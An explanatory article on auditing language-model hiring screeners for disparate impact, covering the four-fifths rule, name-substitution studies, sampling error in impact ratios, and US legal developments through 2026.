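# Statistical power and prompt sensitivity in disparate-impact testing of generative models

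## What is a disparate-impact test, and how is it run on a generative model?

A disparate-impact test compares how often a selection procedure favours people from different groups. Suppose an employer has a language model screen 100 job applications from group A and 100 from group B, and the model selects 50 from group A and 38 from group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applications that are selected, so the rates are 50% and 38%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group B's is 0.76.

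This model fails the four-fifths rule, under which US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. Two more selections from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80, and the model would have passed. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. It is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a legal definition of discrimination. The EEOC was close to withdrawing the guidelines by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

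When selection rates are very low, a small gap can produce a failing ratio, and when they are very high, a large gap can produce a passing one. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares an employer who hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, though the gap is only half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, though the gap is 17 points. Many studies of language models report gaps in percentage points, and the same gap can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the selection rates.

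American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice selects one protected group less often, regardless of intent. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, apply both to software. Lawyers often take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that an algorithm should not use race or sex as an input. Disparate impact can arise without such inputs, for instance when a résumé screener picks men more often without being told to consider gender. The employer may then defend the tool on business grounds, but must give it up if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. Zollo and colleagues see no obstacle to applying this doctrine to a language model that decides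 who gets an interview.

### Name substitution

A low impact ratio doesn't show why group B was selected at a lower rate. The selector may be biased against group B, or group B's applications may have been weaker on something the selector can legitimately consider. Economists studying human employers faced this problem long before anyone tested models, because employers see things in applications that researchers' data sets don't include.

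Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, got around it by inventing the applicants. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black by frequency but which many people did not identify as Black.

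Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names for an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. White-sounding names therefore drew 50% more callbacks, and because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the résumés could explain the difference. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67, well under four-fifths, even though the rates differ by only 3.2 percentage points. The same gap between rates of 50% and 46.8% would give a ratio of 0.94.

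Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged limits of their method. It measures callbacks, not hiring. Some employers may not notice a name or infer race from it, and Black Americans with racially distinctive names may not be typical of Black Americans generally. A name might also suggest social class, so they checked whether callbacks were related to the education of mothers who had given their children each name, and found little relationship.

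This design allows a cleaner comparison when applied to a language model. An employer who received the same résumé under four names would become suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model ordinarily retains nothing between separate calls, so an auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the name. Two such versions form a matched pair, and a larger number, one for each name or group, forms a matched set.

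What counts as a "selection" depends on the form of the model's answer. The simplest form is a yes or no. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models real job postings with pairs of invented candidate profiles that differed only in first and last name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with a single lowercase word, "yes" or "no". Most pairs got the same answer for both names, so they show no effect of the name. The measured effect comes entirely from the discordant pairs, where the answers differed. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs out of 24,024. It answered yes only for the White name in 953 of them and only for the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by all 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

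When a model produces scores, someone has to choose which scores count as a selection. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). When the researchers counted only a 5 as a selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. When they counted a 4 or a 5, White applicants were selected at higher rates. When they counted a 3 or above, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, so no single ratio is strong evidence, but the ratings were identical in all three calculations. An auditor can compare average scores without choosing a cut-off, but this gives no selection rate and therefore no impact ratio.

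Other audits have the model rank candidates, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists several. A candidate then counts as selected if they rank in, say, the top five or ten, and each candidate's result depends on who else is in the batch. Raghavan and Kim point out that some employers work down a ranked list until they make an offer, which makes any cut-off the auditor chooses artificial. They consider four-fifths-style tests a poor fit for models that write free text about candidates, because such text contains no decision to count.

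### How a generative model differs from a scoring formula

A formula might award two points for each year of experience and invite every applicant with at least ten points. It always gives the same application the same score, so the only source of chance an auditor has to consider is which people happened to apply.

A language model can give different answers to the same input. It builds its answer one small piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and usually drawing one at random. For a borderline application, the probabilities might be 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no", so repeated calls would return some of each. Statisticians call each repeated run made to measure this variation a replicate.

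A setting called temperature controls how the model draws an answer from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as computed. Lower temperatures give more weight to the more likely answers, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Gao and colleagues ran all their models at zero and treated each decision as deterministic, though hosted models can still vary slightly at that setting.

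Temperature can affect the verdict as well as the noise. Take a deliberately artificial case in which every group A application has a 55% probability of a yes and every group B application has 45%:

| Temperature | Expected selection rate, group A | Expected selection rate, group B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.82 | pass |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | fail |
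| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | fail |

Real applications vary much more than these. Most are clear acceptances or clear rejections, for which temperature hardly matters, so the swing in a real audit should be much smaller. Still, temperature can change the result for the same model. Zollo and colleagues worry about this kind of change because users can often adjust the sampling settings after a developer has tested and released a model.

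The prompt is also part of the selection procedure, just as the questions are part of a written exam. Gao and colleagues asked for one word, while Gaebler and colleagues supplied a job description, a résumé and an interview transcript, and asked for a prose summary, an overall rating, and scores for experience, professionalism and fit. Two employers who use the same model with prompts this different are running different selection procedures, so testing one does not automatically test the other.

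The EEOC's guidelines call for employers to administer and score selection procedures under standardized conditions. For a language model, those conditions would have to include the exact prompt wording, the temperature, the model version and the rule for turning replies into decisions, which is easy to overlook. Gao and colleagues, for example, took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply and excluded replies that contained neither.

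### Two tests that can disagree

A name-substitution audit holds the application fixed and varies the name. If the decision changes by more than it would across repeated calls with the same prompt, the name caused the change, which is close to the idea of disparate treatment. Disparate-impact law is about the people who actually applied, whose applications differ in schooling, work history and much else. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because an auditor can compute an impact ratio in both cases.

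The employer in the opening example has 100 applicants from each group. For simplicity, this example assumes that the model's answers do not vary between calls. A name-blind model selects everyone with two years of unbroken employment, which is 50 people from group A and 38 from group B, so the impact ratio is 0.76, as before. If an auditor resubmits group B's files under group A names, the model selects the same 38 people, because the name has no effect on its selections.

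Suppose the employer instead uses a model that penalises group B names, and has a different pool in which 50 people from group A and 60 from group B meet the requirement. The model rejects 15 of those 60 because of their names. It selects 50 people from group A and 45 from group B, so it comfortably passes the disparate-impact test. Resubmitting group B's files under group A names raises the number selected from 45 to 60.

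| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio, real applicants | Group B's files selected under group A names | Impact ratio, same files with names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-blind model | 50 | 38 | 0.76 (fail) | 38 | 1.00 (pass) |
| Name-penalising model | 50 | 45 | 0.90 (pass) | 60 | 0.75 (fail) |

Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same applicants. They could not tell from the impact ratios alone whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications. They then made eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and a few other signals such as the college attended. Across the eight models they audited, the versions presented as women scored moderately higher than those presented as men, and the Asian, Black and Hispanic versions generally scored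 moderately higher than the White ones.

When they removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. If the names had been producing the disparities between real applicants, the ratios should have moved towards 1. This may be partly because the models could still infer race and gender accurately from the rest of the files. Differences in qualifications could also have produced the ratios, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A name-substitution audit of the blinded system would correctly have found no effect of names, since the system never received any.

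Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found something similar without a language model, using two public data sets, Adult (census records on income) and COMPAS (records on criminal defendants). Correcting the individual decisions that the method had flagged as unfair raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to legal parity. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features that were labelled as merit but still correlated with group membership. Neither data set concerns hiring, so the result supports the logic but is weak evidence about résumé screeners.

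Gaebler and colleagues describe the name-swapping approach as "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact", meaning that it tends to miss disparities rather than report ones that don't exist. That seems right for the name-blind model. The name-penalising model is the exception, because the name audit finds a problem that comparing real applicants misses.

The name audit is more practical anyway. Gaebler's team needed a public records request to obtain the applications, and had to code race and gender by hand from interview videos because the applicants had not reported them. An auditor using invented résumés can skip both steps and test a model before anyone has applied.

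### Power and verdict flips

Either test can miss a disparity because its sample is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a stated size if that disparity exists. An audit with 50% power misses such a disparity half the time, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment found a clear gap in callback rates overall. Among women applying for sales jobs, with about 500 résumés per group, the rates were 8.37% for White-sounding names and 6.83% for Black-sounding ones. If employers had treated the names alike, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. The impact ratio in this subset is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. With only 1,029 résumés, we can't tell whether sales employers discriminated less against these women or the subset was too small to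 show the usual gap.

A verdict flip occurs when a change in the audit, with the model unchanged, changes the result from pass to fail or changes which group comes out ahead. The Texas ratings flipped when moving the cut-off from 5 to 4 shifted the advantage from Black and Hispanic applicants to White applicants. Flips happen easily with small samples. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67 against women. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would be 0.67 against men. A human employer would need another round of hiring to produce that reversal, but a language model at a temperature above zero could produce it in a second run on the same twenty applications.

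## What legal weight does a four-fifths result carry?

The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule knew that one or two decisions could reverse the result in a small sample, and they wrote exceptions for such cases. In the EEOC's text, the sentences after the threshold allow a finding of adverse impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and a finding of none when it is below.

A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if the employer's special recruiting has brought in candidates unlike their group's usual applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a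 longer period, or at someone else's results from using the same procedure in similar circumstances.

The employer in the opening example, whose ratio was 0.76, could use the small-numbers exception. If the two groups had equal chances of selection, a gap that large would turn up about 9% of the time, which is too often for most statisticians to call it significant.

Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. The agencies don't ask for validation if there is no adverse impact, so the four-fifths rule mainly determined which employers had to produce more evidence. Raghavan and Kim point out that validation is technical and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep their ratios above 0.8.

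The federal agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually leave its individual steps alone. A model that filters résumés before human interviews is one such step, so the agencies might not act on a failing ratio at that stage if the interviews offset the disparity. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a balanced final result does not excuse a step that screens out one group.

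Under the other provision, evidence that justifies a pass/fail screen may not justify using the same procedure to rank people. An employer who validates a model as a screen and later starts interviewing from the top of its rankings may need new evidence.

### What courts look for

Courts hear disparate-impact claims mainly under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The plaintiff must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The court then considers the employer's business defence and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Few plaintiffs win by pointing to such an alternative, according to Raghavan and Kim.

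A four-fifths result bears only on the plaintiff's initial showing, called the prima facie case. Raghavan and Kim argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient even for that. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. Some judges have accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough for a prima facie case, but others have refused, particularly when the samples were small.

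A ratio well above 0.8 doesn't protect an employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. More than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. The appeals court still found a prima facie case, because the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

The best-known statement of what counts as "too large" comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand jury selection in a Texas county whose population was 79.1% Mexican American. Over eleven years, the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but the county summoned 339.

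The Court measured this shortfall in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how far a result typically strays from its expected value by chance. For 870 random draws from this population, it is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12 people, so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that, for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more standard deviations about 5% of the time, and three or more about 0.3%.

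Courts in employment cases adopted this language. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts also use formal tests such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%. Unlike the four-fifths rule, these tests account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, and the gap there is only about 0.5 standard deviations. At the same hiring rates, the gap would be about 1.6 standard deviations with 100 applicants of each sex, still short of two, and more than five with 1,000.

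Significance tests have the opposite weakness. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data, a test will probably detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not warrant legal action. This is a practical problem for language models, because an auditor can generate as many applications as the budget allows. Among the 1,396 discordant pairs that Gao and colleagues got from GPT-3.5-turbo, the White name was favored in 510 more pairs than the other name. If the name made no difference and the pairs were independent, the standard deviation of that lead would be √1,396, or about 37 pairs. The observed lead is nearly 14 standard deviations, yet the gap is only 2.12 percentage points. This result leaves little doubt that the name had an effect, but a judge would still have to decide whether the effect was big enough to matter.

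Some courts therefore also consider practical significance, or whether the gap is large enough to matter. They may use the four-fifths ratio to judge this, but often use other measures. Courts have no fixed formula for combining statistical and practical significance, and Raghavan and Kim think judges should be just as flexible with algorithms.

Raghavan and Kim object more strongly to using the rule as a design target. A court asks after the fact whether a practice caused a disparity, whereas developers often run the statistical tests before release, remove whatever data contributes to a failing result, and rebuild the model until it passes. They may do this in good faith, but they can also use it to keep plaintiffs from making a prima facie case. The tests don't measure a model's accuracy, so a model that passes can still assess one group's applicants poorly.

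### Federal law in 2026

Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, but the federal agencies that used to bring them are withdrawing. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability. In February 2026, EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

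Critics of disparate-impact liability mainly argue that holding employers liable for unequal results pushes them to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

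Suppose an employer gets a failing ratio from a small sample and throws out a model's rankings because too many of the top candidates are White. Under *Ricci*, those candidates could sue, and a ratio that might have passed on a second run would be a poor defence. Fixing a model before anyone has applied is probably safer, though the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

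The opinion would keep disparate-impact claims but make them much harder to win. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and other selection procedures would be presumed job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the particular practice, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an alternative that works just as well for the employer, including on cost.

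The lawyers also object to the guidelines' validation rules. They count 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validity study, and 19 and 25 for the other two. They add that an employer often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact without studying results by group, and they think this brings race into nearly every employment decision.

If courts adopted this reading, an impact ratio from real applicants would carry less weight, because differences in qualifications could explain it. A name-substitution audit would probably carry more, since the lawyers want disparate-impact law used only to find likely intentional discrimination, and they expressly allow statistics as evidence of intent.

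For now, the opinion has limited reach. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive.

On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, the White House's regulatory office approved their recordkeeping requirements, without change, until June 30, 2029. DirectEmployers (2026) advised federal contractors to treat the requirement to collect applicants' demographic data as fully in effect. Employers need those records to calculate an impact ratio.

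The EEOC has split its withdrawal of the guidelines into two rulemakings, according to the law firm Seyfarth. One would rescind the recordkeeping requirements and was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. The other would rescind the interpretive parts, including the framework for validating a procedure. By October the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, Law360 reported. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even if the EEOC meets that schedule, the guidelines remain in force in December 2026. The EEOC has also said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

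Some of those agencies are moving the same way. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, though agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, abandoned disparate-impact cases, saying they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

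In October, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a case on disparate-impact liability was headed to the Supreme Court and could have "ripple effects in employment law". A ruling may settle more of this than the agencies can, because it would bind private plaintiffs and lower courts, unlike the Justice Department's opinion.

### Private suits and state law

Losing the guidelines would change less in court than it might seem, because the case law grew mostly out of suits by civil rights groups and private plaintiffs. The EEOC files few cases itself. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive EEOC suits of all kinds in the year to September 30, 2026, similar to the year before. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues that a machine must meet the same test under Title VII as any other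 screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

The leading private case about AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

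Age discrimination falls under a separate statute, to which the four-fifths guidelines have never applied. The Office of Legal Counsel also excluded that statute from its June opinion because the Constitution gives age less protection than race. The age claim in *Mobley*, which has advanced further than the rest of the case, is therefore unaffected by either the guidelines or the opinion. If the agency theory holds up, it also makes the vendor a defendant, and a vendor's records could cover far more applications than any one employer's.

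State rules add duties. Since January 2026, Illinois law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even if the employer didn't intend it. Under California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as are the quality, recency and scope of the testing. A California employer who relies on an audit should expect the other side to ask about its sample size and whether the audited prompt was the one in use.

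### New York City's mandated audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, goes further and requires impact ratios to be calculated. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of both. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no passing ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

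The median rule makes score-based tools easier to compare, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the overall median, so the passing ratio is 0.85. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio drops to 0.66.

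Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of those ratios compared groups by race or by race and sex combined, never by sex alone.

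An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite seems more reassuring. Of the 386 ratios in the 13 reports it examined, 96% were above 0.8. The two studies used different samples, and the earlier one counted ratios rather than audits. A single audit can report a dozen or more ratios, so many audits can contain a failure even when most ratios pass.

The bigger problem is missing data. Many applicants don't give their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half of applicants.

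Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, while another 100 applicants have not stated their group. The published rates are 50% and 45%, for a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. If all 100 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's true rate would be 180 out of 500, or 36%. The ratio would then be 0.72, which fails the test, even though the published figures contain no errors.

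Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Holding the other groups' rates fixed, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Under that assumption, about 29 of the 100 missing applicants in the example would belong to group B, and the worst possible ratio would be 0.84, which still passes. The 70% figure is best read as the share of ratios for which the audits can't rule out a result below 0.8, since the missing data could also push ratios up. The 28% figure is more realistic but still high for audits meant to reassure applicants.

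Some audits contained little evidence. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. One set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, so it provided no evidence about the tool.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

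Local Law 144 also allows an auditor to combine historical data from different jobs and different employers that use the same tool. This produces larger samples, but it can hide failures. In the following invented example, a tool screens for two jobs, with 100 applicants from each group for each job:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
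| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | fail, against group B |
| Office job | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 | fail, against group A |
| Both jobs pooled | 85 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 1.00 | pass |

The tool fails for both jobs, but the pooled audit shows perfect parity. Pooling can also produce a failure when the tool passes for every job, if one group applies mostly to jobs with low selection rates. The federal guidelines reduce this risk by having the selection process assessed separately for each job, and suggest looking at similar uses elsewhere only when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

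Pooling data across employers creates another problem, because employers set different score thresholds for the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose published audits of one vendor's tools contained many identical results, apparently from the same analysis. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit, and the law allows an audit to use none.

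## How often does the four-fifths rule give the wrong answer by chance?

An impact ratio is an estimate even when no data are missing. Suppose a model would select exactly half of each group's applications if tested on an unlimited number of them, so its true impact ratio is 1. An auditor who tests it on 50 applications from each group might see 28 selections from group A and 22 from group B. The ratio would be 0.79, and the model would fail the four-fifths rule, which is a false alarm. A miss is the opposite error, in which the true ratio is below 0.8 but the audit's ratio is 0.8 or higher.

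The federal agencies adopted the rule without checking how common these errors would be. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that an advisory committee on testing first suggested the rule because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people enforcing employment law. A year after the guidelines came out, Greenberg calculated in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) that the rule would often produce both kinds of error.

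### The standard error of the impact ratio

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. If a model selects each of n applications with probability p, the standard error of the observed selection rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 applications at a 50% rate, that is about 7 percentage points. The error in a ratio of selection rates depends on how large this error is relative to the rate, so we divide by p to get √((1 − p)/(np)), which is about 14% in this example.

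The next step is to take logarithms. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 describe the same disparity from opposite sides, but they are not equally far from 1. Their natural logarithms, −0.223 and +0.223, are equally far from zero. The logarithm of a ratio is also the difference between two logarithms, and for small errors, the error in the logarithm of a rate is about the same as its relative error. If the two groups' errors are independent, their squares add up:

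standard error of ln(impact ratio) ≈ √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ]

Each term belongs to one group. The denominator, np, is the number of selections expected from that group, so more selections mean a smaller error. The numerator, 1 − p, is the rejection rate, which approaches zero when the model selects nearly everyone and the selection rate has little room to vary. When the model selects few people, 1 − p is close to 1 and the term is roughly one divided by the number selected. A model that selects 10 of 100 applications therefore gives a less precise ratio than one that selects 25 of 50, even though the auditor tested it on twice as many applications.

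For the employer in the opening example, who selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.16. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed log ratio and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.04 for the ratio, so the data are compatible with both a severe disparity and no disparity.

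De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, attribute the use of this formula for impact ratios to the psychologists Morris and Lobsenz (2000). De Corte and Lievens note that the formula requires at least five expected selections from the smaller group, and that even five may be too few. In one example with exactly five, the approximation gives a 25% chance that a significance test will detect a small true disparity, while the exact calculation gives 11%.

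The formula also assumes that the two groups' applications are unrelated, as they are when different people apply. In a name-substitution audit with matched pairs, a strong résumé tends to succeed under both names, so the two selection rates rise and fall together and the ratio varies less. If a model ignored names and always gave the same answer to the same résumé, its ratio would be exactly 1 for any set of résumés.

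Matching doesn't remove the problem if the model's answers vary between calls. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 24 invented profiles under different names. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 combinations of model, task and condition. In that combination, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet selected 50.0% of profiles with white male names and 64.6% with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77. A separate randomization test also flagged this result, so chance alone is a less likely explanation. The study still treats the ratio as a screening result, because the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and easily produces failures in samples this small.

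### False alarms and misses

With 50 applications per group and a true rate of 50% in both, each term in the formula is 0.02, so the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2. The model fails if the logarithm of the ratio is more than 0.223 from zero in either direction, which is 1.12 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, this happens about 26% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and rates. In every row the model treats the two groups identically.

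| Applications per group | True selection rate, both groups | Expected selections per group | Standard error of the log ratio | Chance that one group falls below four-fifths of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.19 | 24% |

These figures are normal approximations, but exact calculations for the 26% and 60% rows give 26% and 59%. At a 10% selection rate, an audit with 100 applications per group is more likely to fail a fair model than to pass it. At that rate, even 500 applications per group produce false alarms about as often as 50 per group do at a 50% selection rate. This matters for hiring because employers usually interview only a small share of applicants.

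The rule also often misses real disparities. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 50% for group A and 35% for group B, a ratio of 0.70. With 50 applications per group, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.24, and the model passes about 29% of the time because group B's observed rate is at least four-fifths of group A's. An audit of this size therefore gives the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time, both for fair models and for models with this disparity.

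Larger samples reduce both errors unless the true ratio is close to the threshold. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the true ratio is 0.80, and the observed ratio falls below 0.80 about half the time no matter how many applications the auditor tests. Two auditors who each test such a model on 10,000 applications could therefore reach opposite verdicts by chance.

### Comparing more than two groups

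The rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. The auditor identifies that group from the sample results, so chance has probably raised its observed rate, just as it has probably lowered the rate of the lowest group. Comparing the two therefore tends to make the disparity look larger than it is.

If six groups each receive 48 independent decisions and every group's true selection rate is 50%, each group should have about 24 selections, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. On average, the highest count is about 28.4 and the lowest about 19.6, so the typical ratio between them is about 0.7. At least one group falls below four-fifths of the highest about 88% of the time, compared with about 27% if there were only two groups.

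New York City's mandated audits compare many groups, which makes a failing ratio more likely to occur by chance. Where those groups are small, chance could account for some of the failing ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found. Chance also widens the spread between groups' average scores as an auditor adds groups.

An ordinary significance test still produces too many false positives if the auditor applies it only to the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. With six groups of equal size and no true differences, the gap between those two exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. A cut-off of about 2.85 standard errors would bring the error rate back to 5%.

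Auditors who test many jobs or employers face a similar problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts adverse impact separately for each position, and also gives the count after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged results.

### Selection rates and rejection rates

Some contradictory verdicts have nothing to do with sampling. Even with unlimited data, the same percentage-point gap can pass at high selection rates and fail at low ones, and reversing the outcome can reverse the verdict. If a model selects 90% of one group and 85% of another, it rejects 10% and 15%, so the second group's rejection rate is 1.5 times the first's. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) explains that housing cases usually compare rejection rates, and that the rule of thumb there is a ratio of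 1.25 or more. Although 1.25 is one divided by 0.8, the two rules are not equivalent:

| Selection rates | Ratio of selection rates | Verdict at 0.8 | Ratio of rejection rates | Verdict at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 0.94 | pass | 1.50 | fail |
| 10% and 5% | 0.50 | fail | 1.06 | pass |

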